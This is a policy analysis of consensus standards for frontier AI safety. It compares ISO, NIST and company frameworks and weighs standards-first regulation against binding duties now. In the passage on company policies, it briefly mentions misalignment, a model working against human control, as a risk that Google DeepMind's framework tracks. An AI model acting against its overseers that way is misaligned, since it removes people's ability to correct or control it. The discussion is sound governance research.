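# Consensus standards for frontier AI safety and security: why they are missing, and whether to build them before binding rules

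## What a consensus standard is, and what exists for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before releasing a model, most of these companies test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Food producers and aircraft makers test their products against safety limits that people outside the company helped to write. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent limits, so each company chooses its own tests, the passing mark and what to do if a model fails.

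Two developers can therefore test for the same danger differently, set different limits and both call the result safe. They can also disagree about whether the same model is dangerous, even if each applies its own policy correctly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI treats a model as high-risk once it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Amazon's threshold is a model that lets someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge find new, high-value flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, looks at whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding an unknown flaw at least tenfold.

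InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared safety standards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a competitive disadvantage, and cites the pause as a safety decision it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common metric seems some way off, though. OpenAI would set limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

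People who want consensus standards for frontier AI disagree about whether to write them before passing binding rules. Some want governments and philanthropists to fund an open standard-setting process first, with legislation to follow. Others want binding duties now, with the standards written at the same time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. Much of the disagreement depends on what "standard" means, so this section starts with a definition.

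### What makes a standard a consensus standard

The United States government has a working definition in OMB's *Circular No. A-119*, an instruction from the White House Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. OMB (2016) announced the current revision in January of that year, and the White House still listed the circular in May 2026. The circular's idea of a standard is broad. It takes in rules and guidelines for products and processes, test methods, measurements and management practices, and leaves out professional codes of conduct and institutional codes of ethics. What turns a standard into a "voluntary consensus standard" is the body that wrote it, which must work by a process with five attributes:

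- **Openness.** Interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and they can see how the process works.
- **Balance.** A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process.** The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, leaves time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections and has an impartial way of resolving conflicts.
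- **Appeal.** Someone impartial hears complaints that the body broke its own procedures.
- **Consensus.** The participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of objections.

All five concern procedure, so a committee could satisfy all of them and still agree on a standard so vague that any developer would pass. OMB addresses that risk separately by telling agencies to consider, when choosing a standard, how much it protects health and safety and whether its wording is too detailed or not detailed enough.

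In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defines standards by their content. He means a detailed account, accepted by the parties concerned, of how safe and secure the most advanced systems have to be. He says the world could have such a standard without a formal technical standard, because some matters are too hard to specify precisely. It could also have formal technical standards that are paywalled and that hardly anybody reads, which he thinks is common today. A standard that closed the gap would need both OMB's procedure and Brundage's content, and most existing documents have only one of them.

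A consensus standard has wider agreement behind it than a company policy and less force than a law. A company policy binds one firm, which can rewrite it. A legislature can pass a law even if half the people affected object, and breaking the law carries a penalty, whereas ignoring a consensus standard does not on its own lead to a fine. A best practice is a way of working that practitioners recommend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes a series of them without needing agreement from anyone outside the industry.

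The five attributes have one direct legal consequence in America for rivals who want to write safety rules together. Under a 2004 statute, a standards organisation with these attributes is exempt from "per se" antitrust liability for its standards work, so a court must weigh the actual effects of the conduct before condemning it. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a lawsuit in which the testing firm NSS challenged AMTSO, a standards group for anti-malware testing whose principal members included the security company Symantec. AMTSO claimed the statute's protection. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 and argued that the court should not dismiss the per se claims, because whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation was an open question of fact. AI companies that agreed limits among themselves, without a balance of interests or an appeals process, could not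 count on the protection either.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard can become legally binding when a statute or regulation cites it, which saves lawmakers from drafting the text themselves. Under a 1995 act of Congress and an OMB circular, US federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of government-written ones in regulation and purchasing, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The exception for impracticality is broad and covers standards that would be inadequate or fail to serve the agency's needs.

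The circular also covers cases like frontier AI, where no suitable consensus standard exists. An agency may then adopt a standard from another source, write its own, ask standards organisations to develop one, or run a process itself that follows the five principles. An American regulator can therefore act without a consensus standard, provided Congress has given it the authority. This somewhat weakens the argument that standards must come before rules, but does not address the argument that rules written without standards will be poor.

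In the European Union, the European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission accepts the result (a "harmonised standard"), the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it must then justify its own method. This gives firms a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary.

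Courts offer a third route, which requires no legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. Following the standard usually helps the defendant but does not decide the case, and ignoring it helps the person suing.

Each of these routes depends on what the standard requires. If Congress cited a standard that required only a documented risk process, the law would require nothing more of developers. Similarly, a court could not use a standard that specifies no tests to find that a company tested too little.

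### The formal documents: ISO, IEC and NIST

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have jointly published two standards that bear on AI risk. National standards bodies vote on ISO and IEC standards, so these two come closest to the process OMB considers ideal.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. A company following it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard. The standard does not list dangerous model capabilities or set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a certificate is evidence that an organisation is orderly but little evidence that any particular model is safe.

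ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is more directly relevant. It gives guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard for any organisation. A company using it decides what to assess and how much risk to accept, then identifies and analyses risks, compares them with its criteria, and treats those that exceed them. In setting the criteria, the company supplies its own numbers and must decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, keep measurements consistent, and account for several risks occurring together. Senior management is responsible for managing risk, and a separate body oversees it.

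NIST, the American standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (who is responsible), map (what the system is for and what could go wrong), measure and manage. NIST expressly declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It consulted widely, but the framework falls outside OMB's definition of a consensus standard because a government agency wrote it.

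Frontier developers cite these texts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, names ISO 42001 and the NIST framework among its influences. Neither text contains weapons thresholds, so OpenAI cannot have taken its own from them.

### The companies' own frameworks

The specific content is in the developers' frontier safety frameworks, where each company states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards apply when a model has them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more have since made the same promise. Twelve companies had published one by 9 December 2025, when METR issued the latest edition of its comparison of these frameworks.

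METR looked for nine elements across the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how a deployed model can be used | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
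| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies do agree, but less closely than the table suggests. A policy counts for "accountability" whether it promises an outside audit or an internal review. Comparisons are least reliable in the bottom row, because a threshold means little unless the testing behind it is thorough. A developer that makes only a weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities will judge the model safer than a more thorough rival would.

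The policies also cover different dangers. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, meaning a model that might work against human control. Cohere's includes malware and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, which most of the others don't cover.

Any such comparison goes out of date quickly. METR's edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In February, Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026), and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the mitigations that Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do.

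In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework that describes how it says it meets its legal obligations. Its underlying policy is still the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous capability. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026, after its Astra model neared the policy's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

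### How the two kinds of document compare

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards from other fields at each stage of risk management. The memo was published in October 2025 by a group centred on Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It found the formal standards systematic but abstract and slow to change, and the company frameworks specific but uneven.

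The sharpest difference is in what a threshold measures. In several high-risk industries, it measures a rate of harm. Aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The AI companies' thresholds mostly describe a capability in words, such as an ability to help a novice build a weapon. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to use the capability and how bad the result would be, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks seldom connect test results to either. They could not tell whether two tiers in the same company's framework, one for weapons and one for automated research, represented the same level of risk.

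The formal standards have gaps too. They rarely include external stress-testing, or the practice in some frameworks of running a quick test first and a deeper one if the first raises a warning. They seldom include safeguards such as misuse filters and staged release. The general standards also lack explicit procedures for reporting serious incidents, which some of the companies have.

Company policies can also change faster than consensus standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC's review periods run from three to twelve years. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 of its policy in under five months. Quick revision suits a fast-changing technology, but it also means that one company decides when to change its own limits. In April 2026, Anthropic added a modest check by authorising its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request external review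 of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

The memo relies on published documents and notes that companies may do more internally than they disclose. This weakens the finding of unevenness but doesn't overturn it, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. The memo recommends combining the structure of the formal standards with the specifics of the company frameworks. That direction seems right, but the hard part is estimating likelihood and severity from test results, and neither kind of document shows how to do that for frontier AI.

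### One risk, followed through the documents

Suppose a developer has a new model and wants to know whether it would give dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer would make somebody responsible for the question, set up a process for assessing it, and make sure an audit can confirm the process took place. Under ISO/IEC 23894, it would describe how the harm could come about, estimate its likelihood and consequences, compare the result with the level of risk it had decided to accept, and look at public information on comparable systems. Under the NIST framework, it would do much the same in a different order. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI does name weapons assistance as a risk to consider. A developer could follow all of these documents and still have no agreed test to run or score at which to stop.

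The company frameworks do supply a stopping point, and METR's excerpts show how much it varies.

| Developer | Whom the model would be helping | Compared with | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
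| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Material help that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Microsoft ("High") | A medium-skilled person for a known threat, or a PhD-level expert for a novel one | Not stated in the threshold | Meaningful help in developing and delivering it |
| G42 | An individual with only introductory biology experience | Not stated in the threshold | Enabling them to develop a biological weapon |
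| xAI | Nobody in particular | No baseline | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted questions on an internal benchmark |

xAI's criterion measures how often the model answers, whereas the others concern how useful its help would be. A highly knowledgeable model that nearly always refuses would meet xAI's criterion but could still cross OpenAI's threshold. A model with little knowledge that answers everything could fail xAI's criterion and stay below OpenAI's threshold.

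The choice of baseline can also change the verdict. A model exactly as helpful as those already on the market may give a novice a great deal of help compared with the tools of 2021, but almost none compared with existing tools, if those include the other models. If the baseline moves in this way, each release in a series could add a little and pass while the total help available to a novice kept growing. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem but requires a comparison with a world that gets harder to reconstruct each year.

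The developers also respond differently once a model crosses a threshold. At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which GovAI summarises as access controls, security controls and classifiers that guard the model. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert create a dangerous new agent or carry out the whole process without human intervention, the policy also requires safeguards during development.

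Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, which can help rule a capability out but cannot establish that it is present. It then adds expert testing and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule the capability out. This is cautious, but another developer with the same evidence and the same wording could decide otherwise without breaking any rule.

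The law has so far left most of these choices to developers. The EU's Code of Practice has signatories define their own measurable risk tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. In the passages METR quotes, the bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and leaves developers to decide which test results would signal one.

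## The case for funding open standard-setting before binding rules

In 2024, California came close to regulating frontier models through Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against mass casualties and other critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Several of the bill's critics supported safety regulation in principle, but objected that nobody knew how to tell whether a developer had complied. Their objection is the starting point for a more general case for writing standards first:

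1. A binding safety rule needs a test of compliance.
2. For frontier AI, nobody has agreed on the test.
3. A legislature that writes its own test will either fix a poor one in law or leave the choice to the largest firms.
4. An open forum with enough money could find a better test.
5. So public money should go to such a forum before the legislature passes binding rules.

This case combines several people's views. Law professors make most of the argument about legislatures and forums, a member of Congress argues that the tests are missing, and the writer keenest on public money wants it for research. Someone could accept some steps and reject others, for example by agreeing that the tests are missing but still wanting the law first.

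### Why a rule would need a test

The European Union's AI Act requires impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026), Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, finds it hard to see how anyone could carry one out without a standard to measure the system against. His interest in standards is largely commercial. An AI product usually passes through several companies: one supplies data, another trains a general model, a third adapts it to a task, and a fourth sells it to a hospital or a bank. Each company has to know which jobs the others are handling and, unless it trusts them completely, check their work. To do that, the companies need a shared, precise expectation of what the work should be, which a standard provides. Yoo therefore calls standards "enabling infrastructure" for the whole chain.

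The same reasoning applies to a law that sets how safe a model must be, but many useful laws have no such requirement. An official enforcing a duty to publish a safety plan mainly has to check whether the company published one. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't require a capability test, and even a duty of care can work without an agreed test, as negligence law does.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that American AI firms already face negligence claims. Mueller and Yoo still dislike vague duties, because a firm can be penalized without ever having had concrete guidance on how to avoid it. They think small firms suffer most, because these firms can't afford specialists to work out what the regulator wants.

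SB 1047 had this problem. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all support open-source AI, objected that the definition was open-ended because it specified only that developers didn't need full or practical certainty. They wanted the legislature to define the term in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses.

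A rule needs a test if it sets a technical requirement that a developer must meet before release, but not if it only requires disclosure. A general duty of care is somewhere in between.

### The missing test

Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the argument most directly. She told State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. As she read it, the bill required firms to follow industry and NIST guidance that did not yet exist, and based their liability on that guidance. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

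Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, disputed her reading. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to Lofgren and other House Democrats that the bill did not require firms to follow NIST guidance, and that NIST had issued some in July 2024 anyway. Lofgren's broader point still holds, because guidance need not define a passing mark, and developers' own thresholds still differ.

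Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as a way to write the best practices of a new NIST consortium into law. NIST launched the consortium the same day, so it had no practices yet. Wiener seems to have accepted that practices come before law, and to have bet that they would be ready in time.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* identifies two gaps in the bill. The Alliance is an association of companies, universities and other groups, including Meta and IBM, that favours open AI development. The bill covered models trained with 10^26 computing operations and models with similar performance, but it relied on "undefined benchmarks" to judge similarity. It also required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. A developer loses control of an open model once somebody else downloads it, so the Alliance wanted to know how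 a shutdown could work before the provision became law.

A missing test isn't necessarily a reason to wait, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) lists the lack of clear safety standards among the reasons to give foundation models more oversight. The Institute thinks regulators should use oversight to learn about the risks and keep updating the standards.

The whole step seems to me to depend on this point, because standards-first advocates have to assume that a forum could get the same information without legal powers. That is doubtful when the information is a company's unpublished test results.

 

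### What a legislature would write instead

Mueller and Yoo think that governments are bad at choosing technical standards, and that putting a standard into law makes mistakes harder to fix. Firms must follow a mandated specification, even a poor one, until the regulator updates it, but they can abandon a voluntary standard when something better appears. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. A regulator who had to choose early could easily have chosen Bluetooth.

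Mueller and Yoo's most notorious example of a bad government standard is the Clipper Chip, a hardware system that would have given American law enforcement access to encrypted communications. A researcher found serious security flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. This is good evidence that governments can design bad standards, but not that those standards get locked in, because people were evidently able to ignore the chip. Mueller and Yoo also acknowledge in a footnote that regulators can reduce lock-in, for instance by granting waivers to firms that want to depart from the specification.

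A legislature could set a required result instead of prescribing a method, as regulators do when they limit air pollution. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this would work for AI, because its risks are hard to reduce to simple measurements. The legislature could also let developers choose their own tests, which is roughly what SB 1047 did. Developers had to identify specific tests, and results on them, that would be enough to provide reasonable assurance. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face thought that some of the required outcomes would be "difficult if not impossible" to certify responsibly. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor for an assurance that nobody would use it to write a ransom note.

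Open-model developers had raised a similar problem in Europe a year earlier. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is a joint paper with GitHub, Hugging Face and others, including Open Future (2023). They objected to several duties in the European Parliament's draft:

- A quality management system normally presupposes a final product and dedicated staff with legal knowledge, and a typical volunteer project has neither.
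- Developers would have to measure the resources they used in training, but open projects often train on computers that somebody else controls.
- Somebody would have to keep a model's documentation for ten years, although many open projects have no formal organisation. EleutherAI itself was an informal group of volunteers for nearly three years.

A large company could meet all of these duties, so the claim that badly designed rules favour large firms is plausible. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They and industry associations predicted that regulating how developers build models, rather than the harms from using them, would hamper innovation. Their opposition doesn't refute the claim, because a rule can burden large firms and still burden small ones more. It does suggest that large firms don't much value the freedom to choose their own tests when liability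 comes with it.

The step also leaves out some legislative options. A legislature could tell an agency to write the test, or it could impose a general duty and have a standards body fill in the details, as the EU often does. Advocates of setting standards first need to show that these routes fail too.

### What an open forum could do better

On the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how informal practice often becomes law in the United States in roughly four stages. Safety experts in industry first converge on good practices through loose networks. A private standards organisation then turns some of those practices into consensus standards. If the government later regulates, it can cite a suitable standard. Finally, international bodies such as ISO try to harmonise the standards across countries.

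Committees of experts can usually update a standard faster than a legislature can update a law. They also turn loose practices into wording precise enough for a legal requirement. If companies, researchers and civil society have all agreed to a standard, that is some evidence it could survive politically.

O'Keefe and colleagues said that this isn't necessarily the best way to regulate technology. Company employees are heavily represented in standards organisations, the public has little say, and many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read. They suspected that the existing organisations would not deal adequately with the safety of very advanced AI, and suggested designing a new one in that case. It would focus on that subject, publish its standards free, revise them very quickly and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. They expected that improving the existing organisations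 or creating new ones would take several years.

A commenter on the post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, pointed out that standards are good at spreading practices from the most advanced developers to everyone else, but have difficulty influencing the most advanced developers themselves. This is especially serious for frontier AI, where those are the developers that standards most need to change. The commenter thought the problem was surmountable and that a dedicated organisation could make sense, but influencing the most advanced developers would be a departure from what standards usually do.

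Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic, partly because standards bodies have to compete for participants. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and formed the World Wide Web Consortium, which successfully standardised the web. But web companies had a strong commercial reason to agree, since a browser that can't read other people's pages is useless. An AI laboratory has no comparable commercial reason to adopt a stricter test for weapons knowledge. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards cost firms money without immediate benefit, and that firms might move to whichever forum has the weakest rules.

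They think liability, fear of regulation and public anger would discourage companies from leaving an open forum to write weaker standards elsewhere. If companies did leave and the remaining participants wrote strict standards, the public could see that the companies had rejected the stricter version. This assumes the public would understand the difference between two technical documents, which seems optimistic.

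Yoo describes more clearly what a forum might produce. He wants standards to cover performance, training data, testing methods, protection against attacks and acceptable risk. His example is a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE, which covers seven common driving scenarios and separates 23 attributes that inspectors can verify from six that only real-world use can demonstrate. For acceptable risk, he follows Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, in comparing a system with what would happen without it. For instance, a self-driving car should have to match a competent human driver rather than cause no deaths.

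Yoo expects standards of this kind to improve safety as a side effect, since companies further down the supply chain want reliable products and the final seller bears most of the liability. These incentives work for a diagnostic tool that makes mistakes, but much less well for a model that gives accurate help with a weapon, because the model is performing well for its user and the victims are outside the supply chain. A forum for frontier safety would need people to represent those victims, and these representatives are unlikely to have a commercial reason to pay for their own attendance.

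### What the public money would buy

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), law professor Kevin Frazier proposes spending public money at an earlier stage. In his repeating cycle, researchers investigate a technology's risks and turn their findings into policy recommendations, then legislators act on those and fund research into whatever is still unresolved. He complains that in 2024 a Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but was far less specific about studying the risks. Companies have little reason to do this research themselves, because it rarely earns them anything.

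Frazier wants an international body to do this work and considers two models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, brings experts together in one place. The IPCC, the climate panel, has experts assess the state of knowledge at regular intervals. He prefers the IPCC model because it needs fewer resources and suits a field whose researchers work in many places. It would also produce something close to the regular statement of expert agreement that a standards forum needs.

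Frazier's main example of the cycle is car safety. Insurers and governments collect accident reports, experts use them to design crash tests, and regulators use the results to update safety rules. For decades before this, regulators had reacted to accident reports that often left out the cause or severity of a crash. Frazier thinks this kind of research should ideally have come no later than the Model T.

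The example slightly weakens his case, though. Insurers developed the early crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims, so private money did much of what he expects public money to do. Regulators also update crash-reporting requirements, so binding rules supply part of the research data. Frontier AI may need such rules even more, because reports of catastrophes would come only after the harm was done.

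The open-model developers Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face applauded SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, "to provide access to computational resources necessary for building AI". Lofgren also supported CalCompute. In Europe, EleutherAI and its co-signatories backed a new AI Office that would coordinate regulators and involve a wide range of participants. None of these groups asked for money for a standards forum. Public computing could help outsiders develop tests, but it wouldn't bring about agreement on them.

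The Center for Data Innovation (2024) comes closer with its call for an "enduring, inclusive, community-driven process" to replace scattered conferences, summits and open letters. No single country would own it. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a state division to issue standards and set up confidential meetings where developers could share their practices, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This forum would have been publicly supported but closed, and it would have come with binding rules rather than before them.

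The conclusion that public money should go first to an open forum has less support than the steps leading to it. Someone could accept those steps and still reasonably prefer to fund research or computing, especially if the tests are missing because nobody knows how to build them.

### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version, the legislature passes no binding rules for frontier AI until standards exist. In the weak version, it delays only technical requirements, such as a test that every model must pass, and may require disclosure in the meantime. Few of the people involved describe their position in exactly these terms, but what they would delay or allow roughly shows which version they favor.

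| Who | What they would hold back | What they would accept or support now |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier | Regulation, until research has identified the risks | Publicly funded research into risks |
| Mueller and Yoo | New AI regulation, unless voluntary standards prove inadequate | Existing liability and discrimination law, and action against firms that falsely claim to follow a standard |
| Lofgren | SB 1047's safety requirements | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
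| EleutherAI and co-signatories | Heavier duties for most open models | Baseline duties on transparency and documentation for all foundation models on the market |
| AI Alliance | Rules on how developers build models | Rules on high-risk uses |

Frazier comes closest to the strong version, writing that "regulation should give way to research", although he is waiting for evidence about risks rather than for a finished standard. Mueller and Yoo go further in one respect, because they would accept voluntary standards as a permanent replacement for new regulation if the standards worked. Australia has adopted a similar policy. According to Yoo, the Productivity Commission advised the government to treat AI-specific regulation as a "last resort" and to pause its plans for mandatory guardrails while it looked for gaps in existing law. The government has since said it will not proceed with those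 plans for now.

Lofgren and the open-model developers are closer to the weak version. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said that any risk framework should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the matter. EleutherAI and its co-signatories were willing to accept much more law than that, including heavier duties for models that companies deploy commercially or that cross a threshold, provided the AI Office reviewed those duties periodically. The AI Alliance doesn't fit either version well, because it mainly objects to regulating models rather than their uses, and better standards might not change its position.

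Senate Bill 53, which California passed after the veto, matches the weak version. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to issue a transparency report for each model they release. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes this approach as light-touch. Yoo mentions recent disclosure laws without opposing them, but he wants someone to check that their benefits justify the burden.

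The weak version is easier to defend. A disclosure rule doesn't need an agreed safety test, so the argument for waiting doesn't apply to it. The information developers publish could also help a standards forum write such a test. But a developer can disclose a low standard and still comply fully with the law.

### When "first" would end

The strongest objection in principle to developing standards first is that the work has no natural end date. A standards committee can nearly always justify another year, particularly when models change faster than it can agree on tests. A company that wants no rules could block them by joining the forum and raising a reasonable objection at every meeting, because a consensus process has to give each objection a fair hearing. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that procedural safeguards could cause delay, which is partly why they suggest a new organisation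 with faster procedures.

A supporter could reply that the legislature can fix an end date in advance. It would fund the forum now and pass a law that specifies what happens if no adequate standard exists after, say, two years. Alternatively, it could use a sunset clause, under which developers' exemption from technical rules expires on a given date unless legislators vote to renew it. Political deadlock would then bring the rules into force instead of blocking them.

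Mueller and Yoo propose a looser arrangement in which the government monitors voluntary standards, periodically assesses whether to intervene and keeps the threat of regulation credible. But they set no date, and a threat to regulate isn't very credible when the legislature struggles to pass laws. Gandhi described Congress as "mired in gridlock" on AI regulation in 2024.

A deadline only works if companies would rather agree on a standard than accept what happens without one. If missing the date has no consequences, they can stall. If missing it triggers a detailed technical rule that legislators wrote years earlier, the result could be the poorly designed test that the approach was supposed to avoid. If the consequences are tolerable for Google but ruinous for a volunteer project, Google could hold out for the standard it wants. Somebody independent also has to judge whether the standard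 is adequate, because otherwise the forum could meet the deadline with a vague one.

A better default might be to let an agency write a temporary test from whatever the forum had produced by then, and require the agency to review the test regularly. The EU has tried a related idea with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* describes as a temporary measure while the EU develops more detailed standards. The Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, joined the drafting, found problems in the first draft that would have made compliance impossible for open-source projects, and says it helped fix them. Open-model developers thus got a say in the rules through a forum that existed because a binding law required the code.

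With a deadline of this kind, the legislature would have to pass a binding law at the start and could delay only its technical requirements. Supporters of the weak version could accept that, though supporters of the strong version could not. Those who accepted it would still disagree with people who want binding duties now, but mostly about how long the delay should be.

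## The case for binding duties now, with standards written alongside

Most people who want binding rules now also want consensus standards, but they don't think the rules have to wait for them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of this position. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought regulating frontier AI would take a process for writing safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply.

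They wanted safety and ethics experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives to write the standards together and revise them often. They thought companies could start by certifying themselves, but doubted that this would be enough, because a standard protects nobody if developers ignore it. They considered fines, publicly naming offenders, and requiring a licence to develop or release a model.

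They were also wary of acting too soon, which could write a poor understanding of the technology into law. So they asked for early investment in standards and testing methods, and thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities. In 2023, they did not think released models had severely dangerous capabilities yet. A supporter of standards first could agree with much of this. People who want binding duties now also argue that the risks are growing faster than the standards.

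### Why a developer would agree to a strict standard

Brundage thinks governing frontier AI takes standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers are following them. The evidence can come from what companies publish, from outside assessors who see internal documents, and from whistleblowers. If whistleblowers are strongly protected, a lack of reports is also some evidence of compliance, because an employee who saw a flagrant violation would probably have reported it. Without good evidence, companies suspect their rivals of cutting corners and have more reason to do the same.

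The biggest weakness of a standards forum with no law behind it is the incentives it gives developers. If a developer agreed to two months of extra testing before each release, it would bear the whole burden of the delay, while most of the benefit would go to the public and a rival that refused would gain two months. The developer therefore has a good reason to argue for a standard that matches what it already does.

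A legal duty changes this calculation. The rival has to bear the cost too, and a company that could be fined for inadequate precautions has a reason to help write the standard, since that is one way to find out what "adequate" means.

Brundage would prefer Congress to fine developers that violate a specific set of safety and security standards, while encouraging them to report mistakes honestly. He would also use insurance premiums, purchasing requirements and checks by investors, partly so that capturing one institution wouldn't weaken the whole system. His scheme doesn't settle whether standards or binding duties should come first, though. Fines for violating specific standards require those standards to exist, and he accepts that people may prefer private incentives to government ones.

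The argument from incentives also has a gap, because a duty gives companies a reason to want a clear standard but not necessarily a strict one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, whereas startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The largest companies might welcome a standard that is expensive to document but easy for them to pass.

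### Why not wait for agreement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for urgency because AI is advancing quickly and political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In June 2026 he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz (2026) reported.

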